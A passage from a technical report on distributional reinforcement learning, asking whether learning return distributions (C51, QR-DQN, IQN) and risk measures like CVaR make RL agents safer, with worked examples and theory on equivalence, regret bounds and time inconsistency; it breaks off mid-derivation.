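# Does learning return distributions make reinforcement learning agents safer?

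## What a return distribution is, and how safety is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most agents learn the average total reward that will follow each available action. Distributional reinforcement learning replaces that average with a probability distribution over the possible totals. Two actions with the same average can have very different worst results, and an agent that stores only averages cannot distinguish between them. Many researchers therefore hope that agents that learn distributions will be better at avoiding rare disasters.

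Learning a return distribution is different from using it to choose actions, and neither ensures that the distribution is accurate. An agent can learn a full distribution but choose actions using only its average. It can also act very cautiously based on a distribution that is wrong.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the positions of the pieces in a game, and picks an action. The environment responds with a numerical reward and a new state. Chance may affect both, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

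The return is the sum of rewards from some point on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step after the first reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The return is random because the policy's choices, the changes of state and the rewards are random (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024, *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*). The return distribution, written Z(s,a), gives the probabilities of all the returns that can follow action a in state s under a given policy. A scalar agent learns only its mean, Q(s,a).

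Suppose action A always gives a return of 10, while action B gives 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. The mean return of B is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 20 = 10.4, so an agent that compares means picks B and gets −20 one time in twenty on average.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Agents seldom wait until the end of an episode to learn from it. They bootstrap, which means that they train an estimate towards a target built from their own later estimates. For a scalar agent the basis is the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over chance and S′ and A′ for the next state and action:

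Q(s,a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′,A′)]

After each step the agent adds the reward it received to γ times its estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate a small way towards the sum. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out of this equation:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′,A′)

The raised D means the two sides are equal in distribution. They take the same values with the same probabilities, but a draw from one may differ from a draw from the other.

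Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the best action in the next state is B. To make an update, the agent takes the distribution it has stored for B and multiplies each possible return by 0.9, which changes 12 to 10.8 and −20 to −18. It then adds the reward, which gives 11.8 and −17. The probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.05. The agent moves its stored distribution for the earlier state and action towards this result, called the target. If the same action sometimes leads to other states, later updates produce other targets, and the stored distribution settles towards a mixture of them. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeating the exact version of this update converges to the true return distribution.

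An agent cannot keep computing exact return distributions for long, because the number of possible returns grows too quickly. Bellemare's university lecture slides, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid on which the agent can move in four directions. If each neighbouring state has m possible returns, the current state may have 4m, and the number multiplies again at every further step. Any practical agent therefore has to approximate the distribution using a fixed amount of memory.

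### Three ways to store a distribution

C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues introduced with their equation, fixes the possible returns in advance and learns their probabilities. The designer chooses a lowest and a highest return and spaces a set of values, called atoms, evenly across this range. Experiments on Atari video games used 51 atoms, which gave the algorithm its name, and a range from −10 to 10, so neighbouring atoms were 0.4 apart. For each action, a neural network outputs one score per atom, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

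After the shrinking and shifting, the target's values almost never land on atoms, so C51 splits the probability of each value between the two nearest atoms, with the larger share going to the nearer one. For example, a value of 3.1 falls between the atoms at 2.8 and 3.2, so a quarter of its probability goes to 2.8 and three quarters to 3.2. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, from this projected target to the network's output. The split preserves the mean but widens the spread a little each time. Any value beyond the range goes to the nearest end atom, so the designer has to know beforehand how bad returns can get. With limits of −10 and 10, the loss of 20 in action B would be recorded as a loss of 10.

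*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an algorithm that instead fixes the probabilities and learns the values, so the designer no longer has to set a range of values. For each action, QR-DQN stores N values, each with probability 1/N. It trains each one to match a particular quantile, the value that the return falls at or below with a stated probability. These stated probabilities, called quantile levels, are the midpoints of N equal slices of the range from 0 to 1. With five values, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The Atari experiments used 200 values.

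To learn a quantile the agent needs only to know whether each target falls above or below its estimate. Rowland and colleagues derive the rule from ordinary learning of averages by swapping the squared error, which the mean minimises, for a lopsided absolute error, which the quantile minimises. For an estimate θ at level τ, with step size α, the update is:

θ ← θ + α (τ − 1 if the target is below θ, or τ otherwise)

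When τ = 0.05, a target at or above the estimate raises it by 0.05α, and a target below lowers it by 0.95α. These steps cancel out when 5% of the targets fall below the estimate, which is then the 5% quantile. QR-DQN applies a version of this rule to every pair of stored and target values, usually with some smoothing for small errors. Without smoothing, the size of the error doesn't affect the step, so targets of −20 and −2,000 lower the estimate by the same amount if both are below it.

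A summary with too few quantiles can miss rare events. An ideal five-quantile summary of action B is 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, because the loss occupies only the lowest 5% of outcomes and the lowest quantile is at 10%. With 200 quantiles, ten of them equal −20 and the summary is exact. Bellemare's slides list the neglect of tails as a drawback of the quantile representation, and even a fine grid stores nothing below its lowest quantile.

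*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the third design, IQN, which does not use a fixed grid. Its network takes a quantile level as an input alongside the state and returns the value at that level for every action. The network encodes the level as 64 cosine waves, passes them through a small layer and multiplies the result into the features extracted from the game screen. In training, the algorithm draws one set of random levels for the current estimate and another for the target, then applies the quantile loss to every pair. Eight draws of each gave most of the long-run benefit. To estimate a mean, the agent averages the network's outputs at 32 random levels. IQN has no preset number of quantiles, so how finely it can describe a distribution depends on the size of the network and the amount of training.

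These three designs remain standard, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses them to teach distributional methods. Later work has mostly fixed details. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants that keep the quantiles in order, so the estimated 10% quantile cannot exceed the 20% quantile. It also mentions a network that learns quantiles together with expectiles, a related statistic based on squared errors.

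### From risk to averages and back

The study of return distributions began with an interest in risk. *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (Jaquette, 1973) ranked policies by mean return and broke ties by preferring the smaller second moment, then the larger third, and so on, which is equivalent to slight risk aversion. *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (Sobel, 1982) gave formulae for the variance and higher moments of the return, and discussed the obstacles to using them in algorithms that trade the mean against the standard deviation. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2010) used the name "distributional Bellman equation". It fitted bell-shaped and other simple curves to the distribution of returns, because maximising the average return does not necessarily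 avoid rare large losses.

In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos shifted the purpose away from managing risk, arguing that even an agent not designed to account for risk should learn the return distribution. Their algorithm, C51, chooses actions using only the mean of each learned distribution. Across 57 Atari games, it reached a median score of 178% of a human player's, against 79% for DQN, the scalar agent on which they built it. QR-DQN also chooses actions using means, so a high score for either algorithm is evidence about learning distributions but not about caution. The textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) covers both prediction and risk-sensitive choice within one theory.

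### Turning a distribution into a choice

To act on more than the mean, an agent needs a rule that reduces each distribution to a number it can compare. One such rule, borrowed from finance, is value at risk (VaR), which at level α is the α-quantile of the return. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For action B at level 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes is half −20 and half 12, so the CVaR is −4. Action A has a CVaR of 10 at every level. A CVaR-greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimated CVaR at each step, so at level 0.1 it takes A.

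| Rule | Action A | Action B | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.4 | B |
| VaR at 0.1 | 10 | 12 | B |
| VaR at 0.04 | 10 | −20 | A |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 10 | −4 | A |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 10 | 10.2 | B |

VaR at 0.1 does not reflect the loss, because the loss is rarer than one in ten. It would stay at 12 if the loss grew from 20 to 2,000, while CVaR at the same level would fall from −4 to −994. This is the main reason to prefer CVaR where the size of a disaster matters. In this example, a CVaR-greedy agent picks A at any level below 0.8 and B at any level above it, so calling an agent "risk-averse" without stating the level is not enough to predict its choice.

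The mean and CVaR are both weighted averages of the return's quantiles. The mean weights all quantiles equally, while CVaR gives equal weight to those at levels below α and none to the rest. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) defines the general case, the distorted mean, as the integral of β′(τ)F⁻¹(τ) over τ from 0 to 1. F⁻¹(τ) is the quantile at level τ, and β is an increasing function whose slope β′ sets the weights. Setting β(τ) = τ gives the mean, and β(τ) = min(τ/α, 1) gives CVaR. Other choices of β favour the upper tail or reproduce people's tendency to overweight small probabilities.

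IQN makes such rules easy to apply, since the agent can change the weights by changing which levels it feeds to the network. For CVaR at 0.1 it draws levels only between 0 and 0.1. With a perfect model of action B, half of those draws return −20 and half return 12, which averages to −4. (Dabney and colleagues write the distortion for CVaR as β(τ) = ατ, the inverse of the convention above on the levels that count; the resulting number is the same.)

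Choosing A lowers the average return by 0.4 per decision, so an agent that plays thousands of rounds with small stakes would do better with B. Choosing A makes sense when −20 stands for something that later gains cannot repair. However, making a cautious choice at each step does not guarantee the most cautious plan overall. Marthe and colleagues proved that step-by-step planning can exactly optimise only a narrow family of measures, which does not include CVaR.

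### Chance and ignorance

The return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. The 5% risk in action B is of this kind, so more experience will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z represents the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment. Both papers by Dabney and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two kinds "intrinsic" and "parametric" uncertainty.

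The distinction matters for safety because many accidents happen when an agent lacks relevant data. Suppose an agent has tried action B ten times. The chance that it has never encountered the loss is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. In that case its data contain only 12s, and a distribution that fits them perfectly is a single spike at 12. The agent would rate B as better than A and free of risk under every rule in the table. The same problem arises in a state unlike any in training, where the network still outputs a distribution with no warning that it may be unreliable.

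Learned distributions can also contain spread that does not come from chance in the environment, and a risk-averse agent treats this spread as risk too. The Atari games in the C51 experiments were deterministic, yet the learned distributions were often close to bell curves. Bellemare and colleagues attributed this shape to the interaction between discounting and the fixed atoms. They also named other sources of apparent randomness: different situations that look identical to the agent, a policy that changes during training, and approximation errors.

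### Measuring safety

Average return is a poor measure of an agent's safety. Dabney and colleagues tested risk-sensitive versions of IQN on six Atari games, using the usual measure, average return. Two risk-averse versions clearly outscored the ordinary one on Asterix and Assault, while the version that used CVaR at 0.1 scored somewhat lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders. They suggested that risk aversion may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which also earns points in many games. That is plausible, but they did not report how often each agent died or how its worst games went, so the scores cannot confirm it.

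A fuller account, which this report calls the safety profile, has four parts. One is how often the agent fails, meaning how often a definite event such as a crash or a fall occurs. It is best to count these events directly, because the return reflects only what the reward function includes. If the designer set no penalty for hitting a bystander, the return distribution will not show the collision. Counting takes many trials when failures are rare. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

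Severity is measured separately, because an agent that rarely fails can still fail badly. The usual measure is the CVaR of the returns the agent actually obtained over many test episodes, not the CVaR it predicted. The profile also covers behaviour under changed conditions, such as stronger wind, a heavier load or a sensor fault. If the chance of loss in action B rose from 5% to 20%, its mean would drop from 10.4 to 5.6, and an agent trained under the old odds would keep choosing it until it had learned the new ones. Finally, the profile covers whether the agent's own risk estimates are reliable. Returns should fall below the predicted 5% quantile about 5% of the time, which an evaluator can check by running the policy repeatedly from the same state and comparing the results with the prediction. The comparison can also expose a spurious risk claim, where the learned distributions show a difference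 in risk between two actions that does not exist in the environment.

The argument that distributional agents are safer rests on claims that need separate evidence. The most modest is that learning the distribution changes how an agent behaves even when it still maximises the mean. The Atari scores support this for agents with neural networks. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning (2019)* accepts that the benefit there is hard to dispute, but finds little theory to explain it and doubts whether it extends to simpler tasks. Even if the benefit were well established, it would be a gain in performance, and safety would be at most a by-product.

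A stronger claim is that agents cause fewer catastrophes when they use the distribution to choose actions, through CVaR or a similar rule. Testing this requires comparing the failures and worst outcomes of agents that differ only in how they choose actions. Otherwise, an improvement may have another source, because learning a distribution seems to help agents learn better even when they don't use it to choose actions.

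Both the cautious choice and people's trust in it depend on the learned distribution being accurate in the lower tail and in the states where a bad decision is possible. Dabney and colleagues made an early check of accuracy in the QR-DQN paper. In a small two-room grid with gusts of wind, they ran a fixed policy 1,000 times from the start state and compared the measured returns with a distribution of 32 quantiles learned over 10,000 episodes. The average gap between learned and measured quantiles shrank during training. But the only reward in that grid was 1 for reaching the goal, so there was no disaster to predict. An average over all quantile levels can also be small while the lowest few are badly wrong.

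## Theory: learning the distribution while still maximising the average

An agent that learns a whole return distribution but picks the action with the highest mean ignores the rest of the distribution. Learning the distribution can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if it produces different means from those a scalar critic would have produced. Whether it does depends on how the agent stores and trains its estimates.

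### When the two kinds of agent behave identically

In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Clare Lyle, Pablo Samuel Castro and Marc Bellemare compared an agent that learns only the mean return with one that learns the full distribution. Both agents start with the same means and receive the same stream of states, actions and rewards. If their means still agree after every update, and both always choose the action with the highest mean, they will make the same choices, so neither can be safer than the other.

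The means do agree when the agents keep a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and the distributional agent updates its entries by mixing in the target. The proof is by induction. Because averaging is linear, means that agree before an update also agree after it, and so after every later update. In the earlier case, where a reward of 1 leads to action B and γ is 0.9, the distributional target is 11.8 with probability 0.95 and −17 with probability 0.05, which has a mean of 10.36. The scalar target is 1 + 0.9 × 10.4, also 10.36. If both agents start with a mean of 5 and use a step size of 0.1, the scalar agent moves to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10.36 = 5.536. The distributional agent gives its old distribution a weight of 0.9 and the target a weight of 0.1, and the mean of that mixture is also 5.536.

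Storing the distribution on fixed atoms does not change this, provided the atoms cover every possible return, because splitting a value between neighbouring atoms preserves its mean. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the atoms must run from −100 to 100. A narrower range can make a distributional agent less safe than a scalar one. If the atoms run only from −10 to 12, the agent records the loss in action B as −10 and estimates B's mean as 10.9. It would therefore still prefer B to the safe 10 of action A even if the true loss were 2,000.

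The equivalence extends to linear models, in which the agent computes each cumulative probability as a weighted sum of features of the state. For these models, the theorem assumes evenly spaced atoms, initial distributions whose probabilities add up to one, and the squared Cramér distance as the loss, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves. Lyle and colleagues also ran the tabular version on a 12-by-12 grid, where it performed identically to Q-learning, a standard scalar method, given the same random seed. In these settings, distributional learning therefore cannot make value estimates less variable or identify the best action sooner.

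### Where the equivalence breaks

The means can drift apart if the agent follows the gradient of the same loss with respect to each atom's probability instead of the cumulative probabilities. This small change can also give some atoms negative probabilities. On the grid, the changed version did better than Q-learning on some random seeds and worse on others.

The equivalence breaks down further with neural networks. In a linear model, each output moves in proportion to its own error, so the weighted sum of the outputs moves exactly as a scalar estimate would. In a network, how far each output moves also depends on the current outputs and on the earlier layers, which the agent is training at the same time. Lyle and colleagues constructed a nonlinear case in which the mean of the learned distribution differs from the scalar estimate after a single update.

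Learning a distribution can make performance better or worse. Lyle and colleagues compared simplified versions of DQN and C51 with S51, which learns a distribution using the Cramér loss, on two standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum. With linear models, DQN learned fastest, and the distributional agents did poorly when they had few features. With a two-layer network, C51 generally learned faster than DQN, although both reached the same final score on the pole task. S51 struggled on the pole task and did far worse than the others on the pendulum. Since S51 also learns a distribution, C51's advantage must depend on something more, which Lyle and colleagues suspected was its softmax output.

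### Why the learned spread need not settle

Repeated Bellman updates converge because each one is a contraction, meaning that when it is applied to two different estimates, it shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ. For a fixed policy, this holds for return distributions as well as means. Bellemare and colleagues proved that in control, where the agent keeps changing its policy to follow its estimates, the means still contract towards the best attainable values, but the distributions do not contract under any measure of distance.

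Their example has two states. The first leads to the second without reward. In the second, one action pays 0 for certain and the other pays 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, so the gamble is better by ε on average. If ε is 0.01 and the agent's estimates of the gamble's two payoffs are both 0.02 too low, the gamble appears to average −0.01. The agent therefore prefers the certain 0, and the next update copies that 0 back to the first state. This update halves the largest error in any mean, from 0.02 to 0.01. But the largest error in any distribution, measured as the average distance that probability must move to correct it, increases from 0.02 to 1, because the estimate for the first state is now a certain 0 when it should be the gamble. Later updates correct this error because only one policy is best in this example.

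If ε is exactly 0, the two actions tie. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) explains that this causes trouble because several optimal policies can have the same expected return but very different return distributions. Some tie-breaking rules can make the first state's distribution alternate forever between a guaranteed 0 and a coin toss, while its mean stays at 0. Using a consistent order of preference among the tied policies gives the update a single fixed point.

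A mean-greedy agent is indifferent between tied actions, even if the gamble pays plus or minus 1,000. The unstable distribution could therefore mislead an operator who uses it as a warning, because it could show a certain 0 in the first state just before the agent takes the gamble in the second. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether such instability arises in practice. They thought that training by gradient descent might average the alternating distributions. The result would be more stable, but it would describe a mixture of policies instead of the one the agent is following.

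### Faster learning when costs or variance are small

None of this explains why distributional agents often score higher. One line of theory compares how quickly agents learn, using regret, the total extra cost an agent incurs over K episodes compared with the best policy. Standard guarantees grow with √K. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved "small-loss" bounds for distributional agents. They scale costs so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and write V* for the average cost of the best policy. Leaving out factors for the size of the problem, regret then grows roughly as:

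√(K × V*) + log K

With K = 10,000 episodes, √K is 100. If the best policy's average loss is 0.0001 per episode, the first term of the small-loss bound is 1 and the second is about 9.

The algorithm keeps every candidate model that explains the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. From these it picks the most optimistic, the one with the lowest predicted mean cost, and acts greedily on its means. The proof uses an inequality between two cost distributions f and g with means f̄ and ḡ:

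|f̄ − ḡ| ≤ √((f̄ + ḡ) × D(f,g))

D measures the mismatch between the distributions. When both means are close to 0, even a moderate mismatch allows only a small error in the mean.

*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) replaces the means on the right-hand side with variances, adding a small extra term. These "second-order" bounds are tight whenever returns vary little. If every policy in a task has a fixed cost and the best one always costs 0.5, the second-order bound on average regret per episode falls as 1/K, while the small-loss bound falls only as 1/√K. Learning a distribution helps most where returns have hardly any spread. According to the paper, this is because the agent does not know in advance that its environment is predictable, and a distributional agent adapts to this faster.

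These guarantees need strong assumptions. The agent's class of models must contain the result of applying a distributional Bellman update to any of its members, which is stricter than the scalar requirement. Searching over candidate models is also computationally hard, even for small tables, so the 2024 experiments used one-step problems. The distributional agent lowered average cost from 0.708 to 0.683 on housing data, from 0.287 to 0.248 on insurance data and from 0.890 to 0.862 on image-labelling data. With three runs per method, the standard errors were between 0.05 and 0.07, larger than any of these reductions.

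Small-loss bounds do not even require a distribution. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, survey how the gap to the best policy shrinks with the number of samples n under three training losses:

| Loss | What the agent learns | Worst case | Small optimal cost | Small variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
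| Binary cross-entropy | Mean | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Maximum likelihood | Distribution | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

Binary cross-entropy treats a cost between 0 and 1 as a probability. Squared error penalises an estimate of 0.11 for a true mean of 0.01 as much as an estimate of 0.6 for a true mean of 0.5. Cross-entropy penalises the first mistake about four times as heavily, which suits tasks where good policies have costs near zero. Only the results in the last column favour learning the distribution. Even there, earlier methods obtained variance-dependent bounds in tabular and linear models without learning the distribution, often by weighting squared errors by variance.

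If the cost counts accidents, low regret means few avoidable accidents during training, which makes training safer. But regret adds up average costs, so the maximum cost of 1 in one episode out of 1,000 counts the same as a cost of 0.001 in every episode. Wang and colleagues (2023) describe their subject as orthogonal to risk-sensitive learning, since their agents choose actions using only the mean.

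The bounds for learning from a fixed set of records are more directly useful for safety, because the agent can learn without making mistakes in the world. The algorithm judges each policy pessimistically, by its worst mean cost among the models that fit the data. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can perform nearly as well as a policy that the records cover thinly, provided that policy's returns vary little. The records must still contain some data on every situation that policy would encounter.

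### Quantiles as a robust way to estimate a mean

The equivalence theorems don't cover quantile critics, which can produce different means even in a table. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, compared ordinary temporal-difference learning, the standard bootstrapped update for a mean, with the average of 128 learned quantiles. An ordinary update grows with the error, so one extreme reward can make the estimate much less accurate, whereas a quantile update has a fixed maximum size.

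They tested both methods on nine small environments, combining three kinds of transition with three kinds of reward, and repeated each run 1,000 times. After 1,000 updates, quantile learning had the smaller error wherever transitions were random, even if rewards were not. Its advantage was large when rewards had infinite variance. In the fully deterministic environment, ordinary learning was far better, because it can take large steps when its error is large and there is no noise to average out.

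This differs from the second-order bounds, which give the strongest guarantees in near-deterministic tasks, because the two results concern different algorithms. The bounds apply to agents that fit distributions by maximum likelihood, while the quantile agent takes steps of limited size. Neither result shows that distributional learning in general suits noisy environments or predictable ones.

Rowland and colleagues also tested whether limited update sizes were the whole explanation. They built a variant that used the same kind of update but replaced the next state's quantiles with their mean, so it learned only the randomness of a single time step. The variant did worse than full quantile learning, so modelling the full return did help in this case. Its updates often had several times the variance, and in several random environments it did worse than ordinary learning too.

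Robustness to extreme rewards can help or harm safety. It is useful when the extreme values are noise, such as a faulty sensor reading. But when they are real disasters, a critic with too few quantiles can leave them out of even its estimate of the mean.

### Gains from the loss function

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) tested whether C51's scores come from learning the return distribution or from its loss, which treats prediction as classification among 51 bins. The paper's main method, HL-Gauss, computes the ordinary scalar target, centres a bell curve of chosen width on it, and converts the curve into probabilities for the bins. The network learns to match these probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, and the agent uses the mean of the predicted distribution.

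On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss outscored both C51 and an agent trained with squared error. Keeping the softmax output but training it with squared error brought no gain, so the loss mattered more than the output format. A method that spread each target over only two bins did worse than squared error, which suggests that the smoothing matters too. The features learned by HL-Gauss were also better for training a new policy, which fits the earlier suspicion that the benefit arises inside the network.

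Two further experiments tested where the gain came from. When the authors added random noise to recorded rewards, HL-Gauss deteriorated more slowly than squared error. When they trained critics to evaluate a fixed policy, so that the targets no longer shifted as the policy changed, most of its advantage disappeared. The evidence on random transitions is inconsistent. According to the paper's text, HL-Gauss beats squared error when the game sometimes repeats the previous action, and roughly matches it when the game is deterministic. A figure caption states the opposite, but the main Atari results, which also used these random repeats, agree with the text.

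The output of HL-Gauss looks like a return distribution, but anyone who treats it as one could badly underestimate risk. In the state one step before action B, the scalar target is 10.36. With bins 0.4 wide and the recommended smoothing, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.3, so nearly all its probability lies between 9.5 and 11.3. Its CVaR at level 0.1 is about 9.8. The true value is −2.6, because the worst tenth of returns is half −17 and half 11.8. In the state where the agent takes B, the targets are sometimes 12 and sometimes −20, so the output can show both. One step earlier, the critic has already averaged them, so the output no longer shows the possible disaster. The remaining width comes from the designer's smoothing, the randomness of a single step and any drift in the targets during training.

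### Noise in what the agent observes

A robot with a faulty camera may receive accurate rewards but a wrong description of its state. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) extends the contraction result for distributional updates to a tabular model with random or adversarial errors in the observed state. It attributes scalar agents' weakness to their squared-error loss, and suggests that distributional agents resist noise better because their gradients are more stable. In its experiments, both kinds of noise harmed distributional agents less than scalar agents.

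This result is more relevant to safety than a higher score on clean data, since an agent should keep working when conditions change, including when sensors are faulty. But the result is about training, and an agent that learns despite noisy observations may still crash when a sensor fails in use. Stable gradients may also be possible without learning a return distribution, as the success of HL-Gauss with noisy rewards suggests.

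Better learning reduces accidents caused by an agent's mistakes about average returns, but it doesn't reduce accidents that are worth risking for a higher average, and it can make them more common. A poorly trained agent might choose the safe action A by mistake, while a mean-greedy agent with a better critic will choose B more reliably and so suffer its rare loss more often. Simulator experiments are needed to tell which effect is larger in a given task.

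## Theory: which risk preferences an agent can optimise

To make an agent reject action B because of its rare loss, the designer has to change how the agent chooses. The agent could pick the action with the best CVaR, which it can compute from the return distributions its critic already learns. However, Lim and Malik proved that this CVaR-greedy rule can fail to find the best policy under either of the two standard definitions of CVaR for a sequence of decisions, even if every distribution it uses is exact.

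### Risk over the episode and risk at each step

Static CVaR is the CVaR of the whole episode's return, measured once from the start. At level 0.1 it is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, which is probably what most people expect the term to mean.

Dynamic CVaR applies the risk measure again at every step. Its value D satisfies a recursive equation:

D(s,a) = CVaR_α[R + γ max D(S′,a′)]

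The maximum is over the next action a′. Planning works backwards from the end of the episode, replacing each later state with a single risk-adjusted value and then taking the CVaR of those values. This is convenient because the update is a contraction and the best policy depends only on the current state. But the resulting number is hard to interpret. It can be too pessimistic, because at level 0.1 it takes the worst tenth of values that already average over a worst tenth. It can also be too optimistic. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain 5 or to a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At level 0.5, the gamble alone has a CVaR of 8. The dynamic value is then the CVaR of 5 and 8 with equal probability, which is 5. The static CVaR is 4.5, because the worst half of episodes includes the one in twenty that return 0.

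Static CVaR has a different difficulty: the best action can depend on what the agent has already won or lost. Suppose an episode opens with a random reward, after which the agent chooses between the familiar actions A (10 for certain) and B (12 with probability 0.95, −20 otherwise). Without discounting, the plan with the highest static CVaR at level 0.1 is:

| Opening reward | Probability | Best action | Episode return |
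|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.02 | B | −18 or −50 |
| 0 | 0.58 | A | 10 |
| 40 | 0.40 | Either | 20 or more |

After an opening loss of 30, the episode will be in the worst tenth whatever the agent does next. Only its average return then affects the CVaR, so the agent should take B, which has the higher average. After an opening reward of 0, a loss from B would put the episode in the worst tenth, so the agent should take A. After an opening gain of 40, even a loss from B leaves a return of 20, which is too high to be in the worst tenth, so the choice doesn't affect the CVaR. This plan has a CVaR of 4.08, compared with 4.00 for always choosing A.

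An agent that has just lost 30 and computes the CVaR of what remains gets 10 for A and −4 for B, so it would choose A and abandon the plan that was best at the start. Researchers call this time inconsistency, and people show a version of it in their own risky choices. Optimising static CVaR can also mean that an agent has to stop being cautious after a disaster, which a designer may not want.

### Where CVaR-greedy choice goes wrong

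Lim and Malik gave an example in which the rule fails even though the best policy needs no memory. With probability 0.8, the opening state gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent gets no reward and moves to a fallback state with two actions. A1 gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, while A2 always gives 0.01. The risk level is 0.1.

In the fallback state, the worst tenth of A1's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. A2 has a CVaR of 0.01, so the CVaR-greedy agent picks it. Over whole episodes, the agent then gets 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.01 with probability 0.2, so its static CVaR is 0.01. An agent that always chose A1 would get 0 in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of episodes. The worst tenth of its episodes would be 40% zeros and 60% ones, for a CVaR of 0.6. Its mean would also be higher, at 0.96 instead of 0.802.

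The rule fails here because it applies the 10% level within the fallback state, which only 20% of episodes reach. The worst tenth of those episodes makes up 2% of all episodes. More training would not help, since the agent's estimates are already correct.

In this task the CVaR-greedy policy happens to be optimal for dynamic CVaR, but in another of their examples it is not. The agent chooses at the start between A2, which again pays 0.01, and A1, which leads with probability 0.8 to a certain 1. Otherwise A1 leads to a state that pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. The full distribution for A1 has only a 4% chance of 0, so its CVaR is 0.6 and the CVaR-greedy agent takes it. Dynamic CVaR first reduces the uncertain state to 0, then finds a 20% chance of reaching that 0, so it values A1 at 0 and prefers A2. Few people would give up a 96% chance of 1 for a certain 0.01, so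 missing the dynamic optimum does no harm here. But because the CVaR-greedy policy can miss that optimum, the theory of dynamic risk gives no guarantee for CVaR-greedy agents.

### What planning without memory can optimise

Marthe and colleagues asked which risk measures an agent can optimise exactly if it plans backwards and chooses each action using only the current state and time step. They let the agent store complete return distributions, so the answer does not depend on approximation. In problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous measures that qualify are the mean, the exponential utilities, and measures that rank policies the same way as one of these.

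A measure must pass two tests to qualify. The first, independence, requires that if distribution X ranks above Y, mixing both with the same third distribution does not reverse the order. CVaR fails this test in the fallback example. A certain return of 0.01 has a higher CVaR than A1's gamble alone, but after each is mixed with an 80% chance of 1, the gamble has the higher CVaR, 0.6 against 0.01. The second test, translation, requires that adding the same amount to every return leaves the order unchanged. CVaR passes it, but many utility functions do not. Together, the tests ensure that the agent can ignore both the branches it did not reach and the rewards it has already collected.

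The exponential utility of a return Z is:

U_λ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse, a positive λ makes it risk-seeking, and the formula approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. Action A is worth 10 at every λ. Action B is worth 10.4 at λ = 0, 10.13 at −0.01, 9.81 at −0.02 and 4.22 at −0.1, so the agent switches to A between −0.01 and −0.02. The effect of a given λ depends on the units of reward, so a designer who doubles every reward must halve λ to keep the agent's preferences the same.

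Exponentials suit backward planning because they turn sums into products. Past rewards multiply the score of every available action by the same factor, so they cannot change which action is best. The Bellman equation at step h is:

Q_h(s,a) = U_λ(R_h) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(λ max Q_{h+1}(s′,a′))

The sum is over next states s′, the maximum is over the next action, and Q is 0 after the last step. The equation needs only one number for each state and action, so a scalar agent can use it, and a version of Q-learning exists for it. Marthe and colleagues concluded that learning distributions does not let this kind of planning optimise any more preferences. A distributional critic can still estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy. The theorem only rules out finding the best policy for CVaR by choosing each action from the current state alone.

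### Adding a record of past rewards

The usual remedy is to give the agent the information it lacks. Bäuerle and Ott showed how to do this for CVaR in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), starting from another way to write the measure:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0)] }

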